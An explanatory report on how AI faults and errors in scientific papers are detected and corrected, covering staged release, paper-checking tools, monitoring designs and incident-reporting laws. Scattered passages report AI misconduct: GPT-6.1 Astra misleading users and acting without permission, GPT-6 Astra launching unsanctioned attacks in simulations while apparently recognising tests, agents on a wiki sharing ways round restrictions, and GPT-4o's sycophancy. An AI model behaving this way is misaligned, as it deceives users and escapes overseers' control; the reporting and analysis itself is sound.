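OpenAI has long argued for releasing AI gradually and learning from how people use it. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that nobody can foresee every problem before release, so developers need to release systems, get feedback and adjust quickly. He also argued that a gradual transition gives the public and governments time to adapt.

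The record gives this argument some support. OpenAI's tests missed GPT-4o's sycophancy, which became clear after two days of real use. Test results can also be wrong. OpenAI (2026) corrected the health scores in its report on GPT-6 Astra 19 days after releasing the model, because it had misconfigured the evaluations.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages, limiting it to businesses at first so that they could deal with their vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). The model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

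The classic objection comes from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody knows then what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

A small calculation shows how this applies to a staged release. Suppose that each person who receives a harmful reply reports it with probability q, and that the company recognises the fault after k similar reports. The expected number of harmful replies before detection is

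$$\frac{k}{q}$$

and it doesn't depend on how many people use the model. With k = 50 and q = 1 in 1,000, it is 50,000. At 10,000 harmful replies a day, detection takes five days. If the company releases the model to 1% of users, detection takes 500 days and the same number of harmful replies.

Staged release reduces the harm done after a fault is detected. If the company then needs 20 days to decide on a fix and install it, full release produces another 200,000 harmful replies, while the 1% release produces 2,000. But no company will hold a model at 1% for 500 days. After a few weeks without seeing a problem, it will release the model to everybody. Staged release therefore works well for common faults but tends to miss rare ones until the model is in general use. Real complaints also arrive mixed with unrelated ones, so they are harder to count than the formula implies.

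Learning from mistakes also assumes that people can recover from them. OpenAI could withdraw a version of ChatGPT that flattered people, but nobody can take back data that criminals have stolen with a model's help. Some of the people harmed, like the women and children in Grok's pictures, never agreed to take part.

Defenders of gradual deployment can reasonably reply to Collingridge that a provider can change a hosted model overnight, which nobody can do with a road network. The change is technically easy, though users' attachment to the old model can still make it difficult. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, customers protested, and within days it brought the old model back for paying customers. The reply doesn't hold for open-weight models, because the developer loses control of them on the day of release.

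They can also point out that waiting has drawbacks, because businesses with early access to a model like GPT-6 Astra can repair their systems before attackers have anything as good. This is a strong argument for releasing to defenders first, but a weaker one for releasing to everyone soon afterwards.

On balance, gradual deployment is a sensible way to find faults that are common, visible and reversible, but developers have to catch rare or irreversible ones before release.

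### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI caught one such fault in September 2026. On the 28th, it confirmed that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which misled users and acted without permission (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

The public was never exposed to Astra 6.1, which no correction after release can achieve. Scrapping it also went against the company's short-term interests. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the decision came a day before OpenAI's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. One case can't overturn the general pattern, but it shows that a producer can judge its own work strictly when the evidence is bad enough.

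Jackson still thinks it was wrong to leave the decision to OpenAI, because a competitor with the same test results might have released the model. Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI chose the right standard for release. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, the complexity scientist Andrea Baronchelli compares releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but adds that we can't tell from the published information how likely the model was to cause harm.

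Withholding a model doesn't remove its faults either, and OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford warned in the same collection that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not fix the underlying problem. The incidents after Waymo's school-bus update give reason to take that warning seriously. Hugging Face's experience also shows that withholding a model doesn't protect outsiders from tests inside the company.

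OpenAI may also have been stricter with the unreleased GPT-6.1 than with GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. On the day OpenAI confirmed the decision, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, so it may behave differently elsewhere. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused parts of its work on Astra in August, but it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and kept it on sale after the institute's report. GPT-6.1 may simply have been worse. But journals also reject manuscripts far more readily than they retract papers, and AI companies could easily develop the same habit.

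### Predictions

If the comparison is right, the following should hold for faults that become known by the end of 2027. The thresholds are rough judgements.

- Where a company publishes the dates for a fault in a hosted model, the median time from the first user report to the fix will be under 60 days. A median of more than a year would mean that AI companies are hardly faster than journals.
- Faults that please users or save the company money will take at least twice as long to fix after the first report as faults that annoy users.
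- Six months after the developer of a popular open-weight model releases a repaired version, the faulty version will still account for more than a third of the two versions' combined monthly downloads.
- When outside testers check a behavioural fault that a company says it has fixed, they will still find the behaviour in at least a fifth of cases.
- Faults in private conversations will take longer to detect than equally common faults in public posts. Checking this would require companies' own logs, because an outsider can't tell when a private fault began.

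## Monitoring designs that find faults sooner

Readers find many errors in published papers by luck, and AI companies often learn of faults from complaints. Researchers and companies have tried several ways of searching for these problems deliberately.

### Paid error hunts

Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the flaws they report. ERROR, a programme based at the University of Bern, applies the idea to published research, starting with psychology. According to the University of Bern's *ERROR*, investigators examine a paper's data, materials and code for a basic fee, plus a bonus that grows with the severity of the errors they find. The paper's authors must consent, and they are also paid if their work proves reliable. They promise in advance to act on the findings where the programme recommends it, which could shorten the decision stage as well as detection.

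For the first review, posted in May 2024, the psychologist Russell Poldrack checked a 2018 paper by Jan Wessel that surveyed how other researchers had set up a common experiment. The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* reports that Poldrack looked at a tenth of the surveyed studies and found some wrongly copied values, a few overlooked papers and a coding mistake in a figure. None of these affected the results. Wessel then had trainees recheck every study, and they found more mistakes but also made new ones. The journal's editor decided no correction was needed.

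A later review found a more serious problem, a major error affecting one of the main conclusions of a 2018 paper linking police killings to regional racial bias. ERROR (2025) announced the finding in January 2025 and recommended that the authors seek a correction. The authors thanked the reviewer publicly. The paper had been out for at least six years, so a paid search can find errors that ordinary readers have long missed.

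*The ERROR project*, a July 2025 blog post, reports that the programme had finished four reviews and planned about 100 over four years. At the pace of its first 17 months, it would finish about 11 by January 2028, when its funding ends, though new projects often start slowly. Its budget is 250,000 Swiss francs, or 2,500 francs a paper if it reviews 100. Its value for money is still unknown, and in *ERЯOR*, a 2026 talk about the programme, Elson, Hussey and colleagues list the ratio of benefits to costs as something they hope to estimate.

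False alarms should be rare, because an expert examines the data and the programme's staff judge how serious each finding is. The need for consent is a bigger limitation, because someone who has fabricated a trial is unlikely to volunteer it. ERROR will therefore mostly find honest mistakes.

### Automatic checks of numbers, images and metadata

Simple arithmetic can reveal some errors. Suppose a paper reports that 20 people rated a product in whole numbers from 1 to 7, with a mean of 3.47. Their ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 69 gives a mean of 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so 3.47 is impossible. This check is called the GRIM test, and software can run it without the raw data. It can raise a false alarm if each rating was itself an average of several answers, or if some people skipped the question. It also can't detect errors in samples of 100 or more, where every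 mean with two decimal places is possible.

Image-matching software searches for duplicated pictures in a similar way. Aquarius and colleagues used it and dropped only seven of their 250 suspected cases. This suggests that false alarms are rare when experts review the matches, but it is little evidence of how accurate the software is on its own.

Programs can also check whether a paper was handled by an editor who had worked with its authors. Retraction Watch's *Thousands of research studies violate journal policies* (2026) describes a tool that searched publication records for such collaborations and found more than 10,000 papers at two publishers that broke the journals' own rules. A breach is a reason to look more closely at a paper, but it doesn't mean the results are wrong.

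AI agents can do more complicated audits. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), an agent and a human auditor agreed on 86% of 340 statistical claims. A check of their disagreements found mistakes on both sides, so treating the human as always right would have understated the agent's accuracy. Another agent tried to reproduce calculations from 111 computational physics papers and raised substantive concerns about roughly two-fifths of them.

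### Language models that look for mistakes

A language model can read a paper and list possible mistakes within minutes. In an early test described in *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), models found 7 of 13 errors that researchers had inserted into computer science papers.

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker from GPT-5, with one model listing mistakes and a second removing false alarms. They ran it on 2,500 published AI papers, and it flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. The team examined all 316 flags on 60 of the papers by hand and confirmed 263, a precision of 83%. To measure recall, they inserted 90 errors into copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of the inserted errors.

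Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor. The human reviewers judged that 86 of the 263 might mislead a reader or change a result. The checker had marked 62 of those 86 as substantive, along with 14 that the reviewers considered minor.

The checker flagged at least one mistake in 99% of the papers, which helps explain an odd result from Thelwall. When prompted to check articles in eight journals for "clear errors", three open-weight models flagged most of them, and one flagged nearly all. The models may often have been right, since small slips are common, but flagging almost every paper doesn't help an editor choose which ones to investigate.

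#### Tests with known errors

The largest comparison, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026), tested 12 AI systems on 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers containing 357 inserted errors. One was the researchers' own system, Skepthical, which runs code to check numbers, uses algebra software to check equations and reads the cited papers. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) used ten psychology papers with 100 planted errors.

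Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, used 29 real errors in equations and proofs from the collection in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025). All 29 had led to a correction or retraction. The tool, PAT, divides a paper into sections, spends more computing time on the harder ones and searches the web to catch false claims in its own report.

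| Test | Best system | Errors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues, 90 inserted errors | GPT-5 checker | 60% | 17% of flags, in a separate test |
| Litvak, 100 inserted errors | GPT-5.5 | 71% | Not measured |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, 177 errors in astrophysics | Skepthical | 71% | 3% of flags |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, 180 errors in machine learning | GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions | 81% | 13% of flags |
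| Jayaram and colleagues, 29 real errors | PAT | 90% | Not measured |

These figures depend heavily on which errors the researchers chose. Litvak's first errors were so easy that the models found nearly all of them, and he had to write harder ones. PAT was tested on real errors, which avoids that problem, but there were only 29 of them, so its true recall could be from about 74% to 96%. The model PAT was built on found 55% of the same errors when given a single request.

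The false-alarm figures aren't equivalent either, because Bianchi and colleagues judged each flag themselves, while Zubeldia and colleagues relied mostly on other AI models and counted only flags that were clearly false. Flags about mathematics were the least reliable in their test. Across the leading systems, 30% of these flags were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with about 3% of flags about general problems such as contradictions within a paper.

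Claude Code found 61% of the astrophysics errors when given detailed instructions, but only 29% when asked in one sentence to write a referee's report. It could have downloaded the cited papers in either case but never did. Skepthical, which always reads the cited papers, found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, compared with 27% for the next best system.

Different models also miss different errors. Together, all of Litvak's systems found 93 of the 100. The other seven were all deletions, including the removal of a statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. Selective reporting can make a false claim look well supported, and models therefore seem least suited to detecting it, because the evidence is missing from the paper.

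#### Checking before publication

Before the submission deadlines of two 2026 computer science conferences, STOC and ICML, Google offered authors PAT, an AI tool that reviews papers. PAT reviewed more than 4,700 submissions. In a survey, 12% of 124 STOC respondents and 35% of 733 ICML respondents said PAT had found a problem in their theory that took over an hour to fix. This is the best evidence that AI checks lead to corrections. These corrections were made before anyone could rely on the errors.

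The people who answered may have been those who found PAT most useful, and there was no comparison group. Only 56% of the STOC respondents and 65% of those at ICML thought the feedback was mostly or entirely factual. Authors can dismiss a false alarm about their own proof fairly quickly, but an editor who receives the same alarm from a stranger may have to find a specialist to check it.

#### What happens when reports become cheap

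GPT-5.5 cost Litvak about 30 cents a paper, so checking a million papers would cost about $300,000. If it flagged as many mistakes per paper as Bianchi and colleagues' checker, with the same precision, it would raise 4.7 million flags, almost 800,000 of them wrong. Journals already take years to decide on complaints from people who have studied a paper closely. Sending them every flag would probably delay their decisions by more time than it saved in finding mistakes.

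Software companies have already had to deal with large numbers of false reports. *Bug bounty businesses bombarded with AI slop* reports that submissions to Bugcrowd, which runs bounties for companies including OpenAI, more than quadrupled over three weeks in March 2026, and most were false. Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, suspended its paid bounty because of poor AI-generated reports. Anyone running a checker on published papers should therefore confirm that the serious errors it flags are real before contacting a journal.

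### Predicting retractions from citations

A paper that cites retracted work may come from the same fraudulent business as that work or rely on the same bad data. The Feet of Clay Detector is a tool that finds papers citing retracted work, and its creator has posted comments on more than 1,700 of them.

Mohasel Arjomandi tested how well citing retracted work predicts a paper's own retraction. He based the predictions only on what was known by the end of January 2024, and compared them with retractions from then until October 2026. Of 10.5 million biomedical papers, 4,323 were retracted in that time. The retraction rate was 0.035% for papers that had cited no retracted work and 0.27% for those that had cited one retracted paper.

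That difference arises partly because some journals retract many papers at once, and papers in the same journal often cite one another. Among papers from the same journal and year, those citing retracted work still had about three times the odds of retraction. So the association is real, but of little use for choosing papers to investigate.

| Papers an editor would check | Number | Later retracted | Papers checked per retraction |
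|---|---|---|---|
| All that cite retracted work | 218,561 | 683 | 320 |
| The 1,000 citing the most retracted papers | 1,000 | 9 | 111 |
| The same, leaving out review articles | 1,000 | 22 | 45 |

Review articles cite so many papers that they often include a retracted one, yet journals almost never retract the reviews themselves. Mohasel Arjomandi thought of excluding reviews only after seeing the results, so the last row needs confirmation on new data. Even checking all 218,561 papers would have missed 84% of the later retractions, because the papers in that 84% cited no retracted work.

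Journals leave many flawed papers unretracted, so the share of flagged papers with serious faults could be well above 1%.

The best predictor also changes with time. When Mohasel Arjomandi made predictions as of September 2023, just before a wave of mass retractions, a journal's retraction rate predicted retractions far better than citations did. Of the 1,000 papers ranked highest by that rate, 68 were later retracted. When the predictions were made as of four months later, after the wave, only one of the top 1,000 was.

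### Automatic flags for retracted papers

Once a journal has retracted a paper, software can alert people who use it. Any program with the paper's DOI can look up its status in Crossref's data. Reference managers such as Zotero can warn authors while they are still writing, which seems better than emailing them after their papers are published, as RetractoBot did.

Cochrane uses these data to flag retracted studies in CENTRAL, its database of clinical trial reports. It has since extended the check to its more than 9,500 systematic reviews. Retraction Watch reports that the check has already found dozens of reviews that include retracted studies, and that Cochrane will now examine whether those reviews' conclusions still hold.

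There may be more affected Cochrane reviews than the dozens found so far. Retraction Watch also mentions an earlier study of retracted trials, apparently the one by Xu and colleagues, in which 17% of the affected reviews were published by Cochrane. If it is that study, it found about 140 affected Cochrane reviews, though Cochrane may have updated some of them since.

Checking DOIs for retractions rarely flags a paper that the journal hasn't retracted. The check doesn't show whether a retraction changes a review's conclusion, so someone still has to redo the analysis. The closest evidence on whether such flags speed up correction comes from Wikipedia, where editors repaired citations flagged by RetractionBot at more than twice the rate of other citations.

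### Releasing an AI model to a few users first

The number of people a staged release needs depends on how common the fault is. Suppose that a fault affects a share p of users during the trial. The probability that it affects at least one of n users is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Setting this to 95% gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Detecting a fault that affects one user in 1,000 therefore takes a trial of about 3,000 people. But the company notices the fault only if someone reports it. If a share p of users are affected and a share q of those report it, the number of users needed rises to 3/(pq). If the company needs ten similar reports before it takes them seriously, the number rises to about 15.7/(pq). The table assumes that one affected user in 100 reports the fault.

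| Users affected | Trial size for one affected user | Trial size for one report | Trial size for ten reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 30,000 | 157,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 300,000 | 1.6 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 million | 15.7 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 300 million | 1.6 billion |

All these sizes give a 95% chance of success. For a product with 100 million users, a release to 1% of them would reliably produce ten reports only if the fault affected at least one in about 640 users.

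The reporting rate, q, matters as much as the size of the trial. In the small trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, q was probably close to zero, because people who enjoy flattery don't report it. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy and, in some cases, release an early version to volunteers who agree to give feedback. But the volunteers are likely to be enthusiasts, and are unlikely to include people in a mental health crisis.

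Some faults take time as well as users to detect, like the Claude Code bug that affected only sessions left idle for over an hour. Anthropic now promises gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before wider release, for any change that might make the model less capable. It also wants more of its staff to use exactly the version that customers get. These are sensible responses to what went wrong, but Anthropic hasn't published evidence that they help it find faults sooner.

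### Sorting users' complaints

The trial sizes above assume that complaints about a fault are easy to recognise, but they usually arrive among many others. Let b be the share of users who complain anyway, and f the extra share who complain because of the fault. To have a 95% chance of noticing the increase, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing is wrong, a company needs roughly

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\left(\sqrt{b}+\sqrt{b+f}\right)}{f}\right)^2$$

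users. Suppose that one user in 1,000 complains in an ordinary week, and that the fault adds one complaint for every 100,000 users. The company would need about 109 million users to notice a rise in the total.

If software sorts the complaints by subject, and only one user in 100,000 normally makes this particular complaint, the number falls to about 1.6 million. With 100 subjects to watch, a 5% false-alarm rate for each would produce five false alarms a week. A stricter threshold that limits the chance of any false alarm in a week to about 5% raises the number to 3.2 million, still a small fraction of 109 million.

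Language models could sort the complaints with little loss of privacy, because people chose to send these messages. The calculation shows why sorting should help, but it assumes that the models put each complaint in the right group. A vague message that Claude seems worse today may not fit any group.

### Testing the live system

A provider can also continuously send test questions through the same servers as its customers' requests. This would suit faults like Anthropic's misrouting of about 0.8% of requests. Suppose, as before, that the model normally answers 80% of the questions correctly and that misrouted questions all get wrong answers. The score would then drop by 0.64 percentage points. With an alarm set at three standard errors below the normal score, each test would need about 84,000 questions to have a 95% chance of catching the drop.

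Recording which servers answered each question would make the test far more sensitive. Of 1,000 questions, about eight would go to the wrong servers. Only one in five questions normally gets a wrong answer, so the probability of all eight getting wrong answers by chance would be 0.2⁸, or about one in 390,000. Real misrouted answers were often only slightly worse than normal ones, so the company would need more than 1,000 questions, but probably far fewer than 84,000.

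Providers use classifiers, smaller models that screen real conversations for harmful content, because test questions don't reveal what people actually ask. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, describe a common arrangement in which fast classifiers check messages as they pass, slower ones examine whatever the fast ones flag, and other software periodically searches stored logs for failures that both missed.

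The second check is needed because harmful replies are rare. The model in the earlier example gives 100 million replies a day, 10,000 of them harmful. A fast classifier that catches 95% of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would produce 9,500 correct alarms and about 100,000 false ones. If a slower classifier then kept 95% of the correct alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 9,000 correct and 1,000 false alarms would remain. This assumes that the two classifiers' errors are unrelated. Classifiers trained on similar examples would often make the same mistakes, so more false alarms would remain.

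### Studying conversations without reading them

Classifiers find the kinds of harm they were built to detect. To notice an unexpected pattern, staff need some view of what people use the model for. Clio, a system Anthropic described in 2024, uses a model to summarise conversations, leaving out identifying details, and to group similar summaries. Staff see descriptions of the groups, and the system hides groups with too few users.

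This could help detect bad advice given in private sooner. But hiding small groups to protect privacy also means missing rare faults. If staff could see only groups of at least 100 users, a fault that had harmed 30 people would stay hidden. Sidhu and colleagues also warn that researchers have re-identified people in data with the names removed. A company could reasonably set a smaller minimum group size for signs of serious injury than for faults in spelling or style.

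### Reports from outside researchers

Outsiders sometimes find what a company's own monitoring has missed, as two researchers did when they came across OpenAI's agents on a German wiki. Companies can encourage such reports by paying for them. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* lists an event in Mexico City, covering AI and other products, where researchers filed 107 reports and earned $566,000, or about $5,300 a report. These figures don't show how much sooner Google fixed anything.

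Bounties of this kind began with security flaws, and it isn't always clear where to report other faults, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice. Longpre and colleagues (2025) proposed standard report forms, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a coordinating centre that would pass a report to every developer whose model might share the fault. Sharing reports this way could be especially useful because developers often train models in similar ways, but it would also spread false reports more widely unless someone checked them first.

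Sidhu and colleagues point out that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't. Other high-risk industries use such reports to find hazards before anyone is hurt. A company may be less reluctant to admit a near miss than an injury, but it still has to trust that the report won't be used against it.

### Ranking the evidence

The evidence is much better for designs that monitor papers than for those that monitor AI systems, largely because papers and retraction notices are public. The table lists the designs with the strongest evidence of a useful effect first.

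| Design | Stage it shortens | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models checking papers | Detection, or prevention if used before publication | Measured in several tests, with fixes reported by authors | False alarms for people to check |
| Automatic retraction flags | Propagation | Faster repair on Wikipedia (observational), and dozens of affected Cochrane reviews found | Redoing the affected analyses |
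| Paid error hunts | Detection and perhaps decision | A few completed reviews, one with a major error | Expert time, and authors must consent |
| Citations to retracted work | Detection | Measured in a very large test, but a weak guide | At least 45 papers checked per retraction |
| Sorting complaints | Detection | Plausible, since specific complaints have helped engineers find faults | Vague complaints are hard to sort |
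| Staged release | Detection, and it limits exposure | Plausible for common faults, but it missed GPT-4o's sycophancy | Slower releases |
| Live tests and classifiers | Detection | Plausible, with no published comparison of delays | False alarms, and some loss of privacy |
| Payments and channels for outsiders | Detection | Plausible, since outsiders do find faults | False reports |
| Private analysis of usage | Detection | Plausible | Rare faults stay hidden |

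AI companies could move the lower designs up this list by planting faults of their own, as Litvak did with papers. A company could route a small share of its staff's requests to a deliberately weakened model without telling the people who watch for problems. Because the company would know exactly when the fault began, it could measure directly how long the fault went unnoticed, even if nobody ever found it.

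## Legal duties to report and act on AI incidents

A company that finds a fault in its AI can keep quiet about it for weeks, as OpenAI did when its agents were editing a German wiki. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that set deadlines for companies to report the most serious harms to the authorities. Some of these rules don't apply yet, and most set no deadline for repairing the system.

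### Deadlines in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models and for AI systems in sensitive uses. The sensitive uses, which it calls high-risk, include choosing job applicants, assessing credit and running critical infrastructure. *Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider of a high-risk system to report any "serious incident" to the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces product safety rules) in the country where it happened. A serious incident is a malfunction or other event that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the harms in the table below.

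The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. They must report "without undue delay", but the Act doesn't specify a number of days. Specific deadlines are in a voluntary code of practice, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Companies that don't sign the code must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

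| Harm | Days to report, high-risk systems (Article 73) | Days to report, general-purpose models (code) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 | 2 |
| Serious incident that is also a widespread infringement of EU law across several countries | 2 | No separate limit |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | No separate limit | 5 |
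| Death | 10 | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 | 15 |

A company that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete first report. Signatories of the code must then update the report at least every four weeks and send a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set most of their providers' duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The regulation didn't postpone the reporting duty in Article 73, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But that duty covers only high-risk systems, and the rules defining them don't apply until December 2027,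 so probably nobody has to report before then. Even then, a system already on the market is exempt unless its design changes significantly, though providers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The duties for general-purpose models kept their original timetable, according to the National Law Review. They have applied since August 2025. The Commission could begin enforcing them on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

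### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most advanced models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Sidhu and colleagues set out the law's four kinds of incident:

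- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changing or copying them without permission, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it

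New York's RAISE Act adopts the same definition. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025, her office said developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it had occurred. The law applies only from 2027, according to Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. As of May 2026, they found no other jurisdiction that required companies to report AI incidents as such.

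### What starts the clock

All these deadlines run from the day the company learns of the problem, so they don't limit how long it can take to detect one. If a fault goes unnoticed for a year, the company can report it on day 380 and still be on time. This is a serious gap, because outsiders revealed 95% of the 480 public incidents in Mumtaz and colleagues' study.

It can also be hard to say when a company became aware. The code's deadlines start when a signatory knows, or suspects with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved in the incident. If one of the ChatGPT users who sent OpenAI's leaders puzzling emails in March 2025 had come to serious harm, a regulator would have had to decide whether such emails were enough to start the deadline. A company that investigates complaints slowly may become aware later and so face a later deadline.

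Article 73 makes this harder for high-risk systems, because the reporting period can also start when the deployer (the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the incident. Deployers must tell the provider immediately, which means within 24 hours under the Commission's draft guidance, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

The code also requires signatories to look for incidents by reviewing police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and by telling users where to report problems. This could help companies detect incidents sooner, but the code doesn't specify how often or how thoroughly they must search. Mengesha and colleagues similarly criticise the EU's wider monitoring duties because they require companies to collect and analyse data after release but don't specify a method.

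### Incidents that haven't hurt anyone

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm. If a hospital's software recommends a fatal dose and a nurse notices in time, Article 73 does not require the provider to report the error, even though the software could repeat it at another hospital.

The code calls for data on near misses only where the company can reasonably connect them with a serious incident that happened, so near misses alone would not require a report, however many there were. When near-miss data are required, the company can leave them out of its first report.

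California's fourth category covers some behaviour before it causes harm, but the state's rule on stolen weights applies only if someone dies or is injured. The code instead requires a report within five days of the company learning that its model was involved. The code's approach is better for stolen weights because nobody can recall them, and a warning is most useful before the thief has used them.

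Whether the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face had to be reported depends on the wording of each rule. The code covers a model's whole life, including internal testing, and lists cyberattacks among serious breaches. The attack caused no death or injury, so a duty to report it in California would probably depend on whether the models had deceived OpenAI and how dangerous that deception was. The edits to the German wiki would be harder still to classify. The agents were sharing ways round the company's restrictions, which is worrying, but it isn't obvious that they caused serious harm or greatly raised the risk of a catastrophe.

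### Duties to repair, withdraw and warn

Because a company could report a fault on time without fixing it, Article 73 of the EU AI Act also requires the provider to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It sets no number of days for the repair, but the market surveillance authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report, which can include withdrawing the system from the market.

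Even these limits can be too slow for a popular product. X and xAI knew about Grok's sexualised images on 28 December 2025. Suppose that Article 73 had applied and the company and the authority had each used all the time allowed. Under the 15-day limit, the authority would have acted by 19 January, five days after xAI extended its block to all versions of Grok. Under the two-day limit for widespread infringements, it would have acted by 6 January. At its average rate, Grok had produced about 2.5 million of the estimated 3 million images by that date.

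Legal duties could occasionally delay a repair. Under Article 73, a provider investigating an incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists software updates and configuration changes among the alterations to consider. A cautious lawyer might therefore hold up a rollback like OpenAI's, although a rollback is arguably a repair rather than part of an investigation. The provider doesn't have to wait for permission, so the delay should be short if the provider has a notification form ready and keeps a copy of the faulty version.

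A separate article of the AI Act requires providers to correct, disable, withdraw or recall a high-risk system that breaks the rules, and to inform the organisations using it. This is the Act's closest equivalent to the letters that American carmakers must send to owners, but it is among the postponed rules, and it doesn't require providers to write to the people affected, such as someone whose job application the system wrongly rejected.

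The 2026 regulation created a narrower duty that took effect on 2 December 2026. It bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban extends to general image generators that could foreseeably be misused to make such material, unless the provider has adequate safeguards and corrects misuse it observes or others report. The regulation sets no deadline for the correction, but a provider can no longer comply by reporting the misuse alone.

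The AI Office supervises AI systems built by the same company as their underlying model, with some exceptions, and AI on the largest online platforms. It can order a company to comply and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. Daily penalties suit faults that do more damage each day, but they start only after the office has issued a decision. If a national authority asks the office to act, the office has up to four months to say whether it will.

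### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them 19 days later, on 1 July. An October 2026 Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice.

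The case shows that a government can have a hosted model withdrawn without waiting for its developer to agree. That could make the decision stage much shorter when a company is reluctant to act. Withdrawal would have been far less effective for an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

Export controls, however, are a poor tool for correcting ordinary faults. They exist to keep technology from certain recipients, so they include no test for whether a model gives users dangerous advice or whether a repair has worked. Withdrawing a whole model also takes it away from people who were using it safely. A recall law could instead let the government order a company to switch off one feature, and could specify what evidence the company needs before switching it back on.

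### What the filings could reveal

Outsiders can't yet use these reports to measure how quickly companies correct faults. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither the EU nor the two states require anyone to publish the reports, and that European reports go to different bodies, which have no duty to combine them. SB 53 does require the Office of Emergency Services to produce an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027.

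The reports should contain dates that the Retraction Watch database lacks. Under the code, reports include the start and end dates of each incident, and Sidhu and colleagues note that the Commission's draft form for high-risk systems also includes the detection date. Subtracting the start date from the detection date would give the time to detection. The end date is less clear because the form doesn't specify whether it is the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. For Grok's pictures, which stayed online after xAI restricted the system, those dates could be months apart.

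Mengesha and colleagues explain that the number of reports depends on how widely people use AI, how readily they report incidents, and how often a use causes harm. If reports doubled while use tripled, for example, reports per use would fall by a third. Regulators would need usage figures from the companies to tell whether systems were becoming safer.

### Objections to wider reporting

The main objection to requiring more reports is that officials would have too many to read. For this reason, the Commission's draft guidance interprets the law narrowly. Companies would have to report breaches of fundamental rights only when they are significant and on a large scale. For example, they would have to report recruitment software that excludes people because of their ethnicity.

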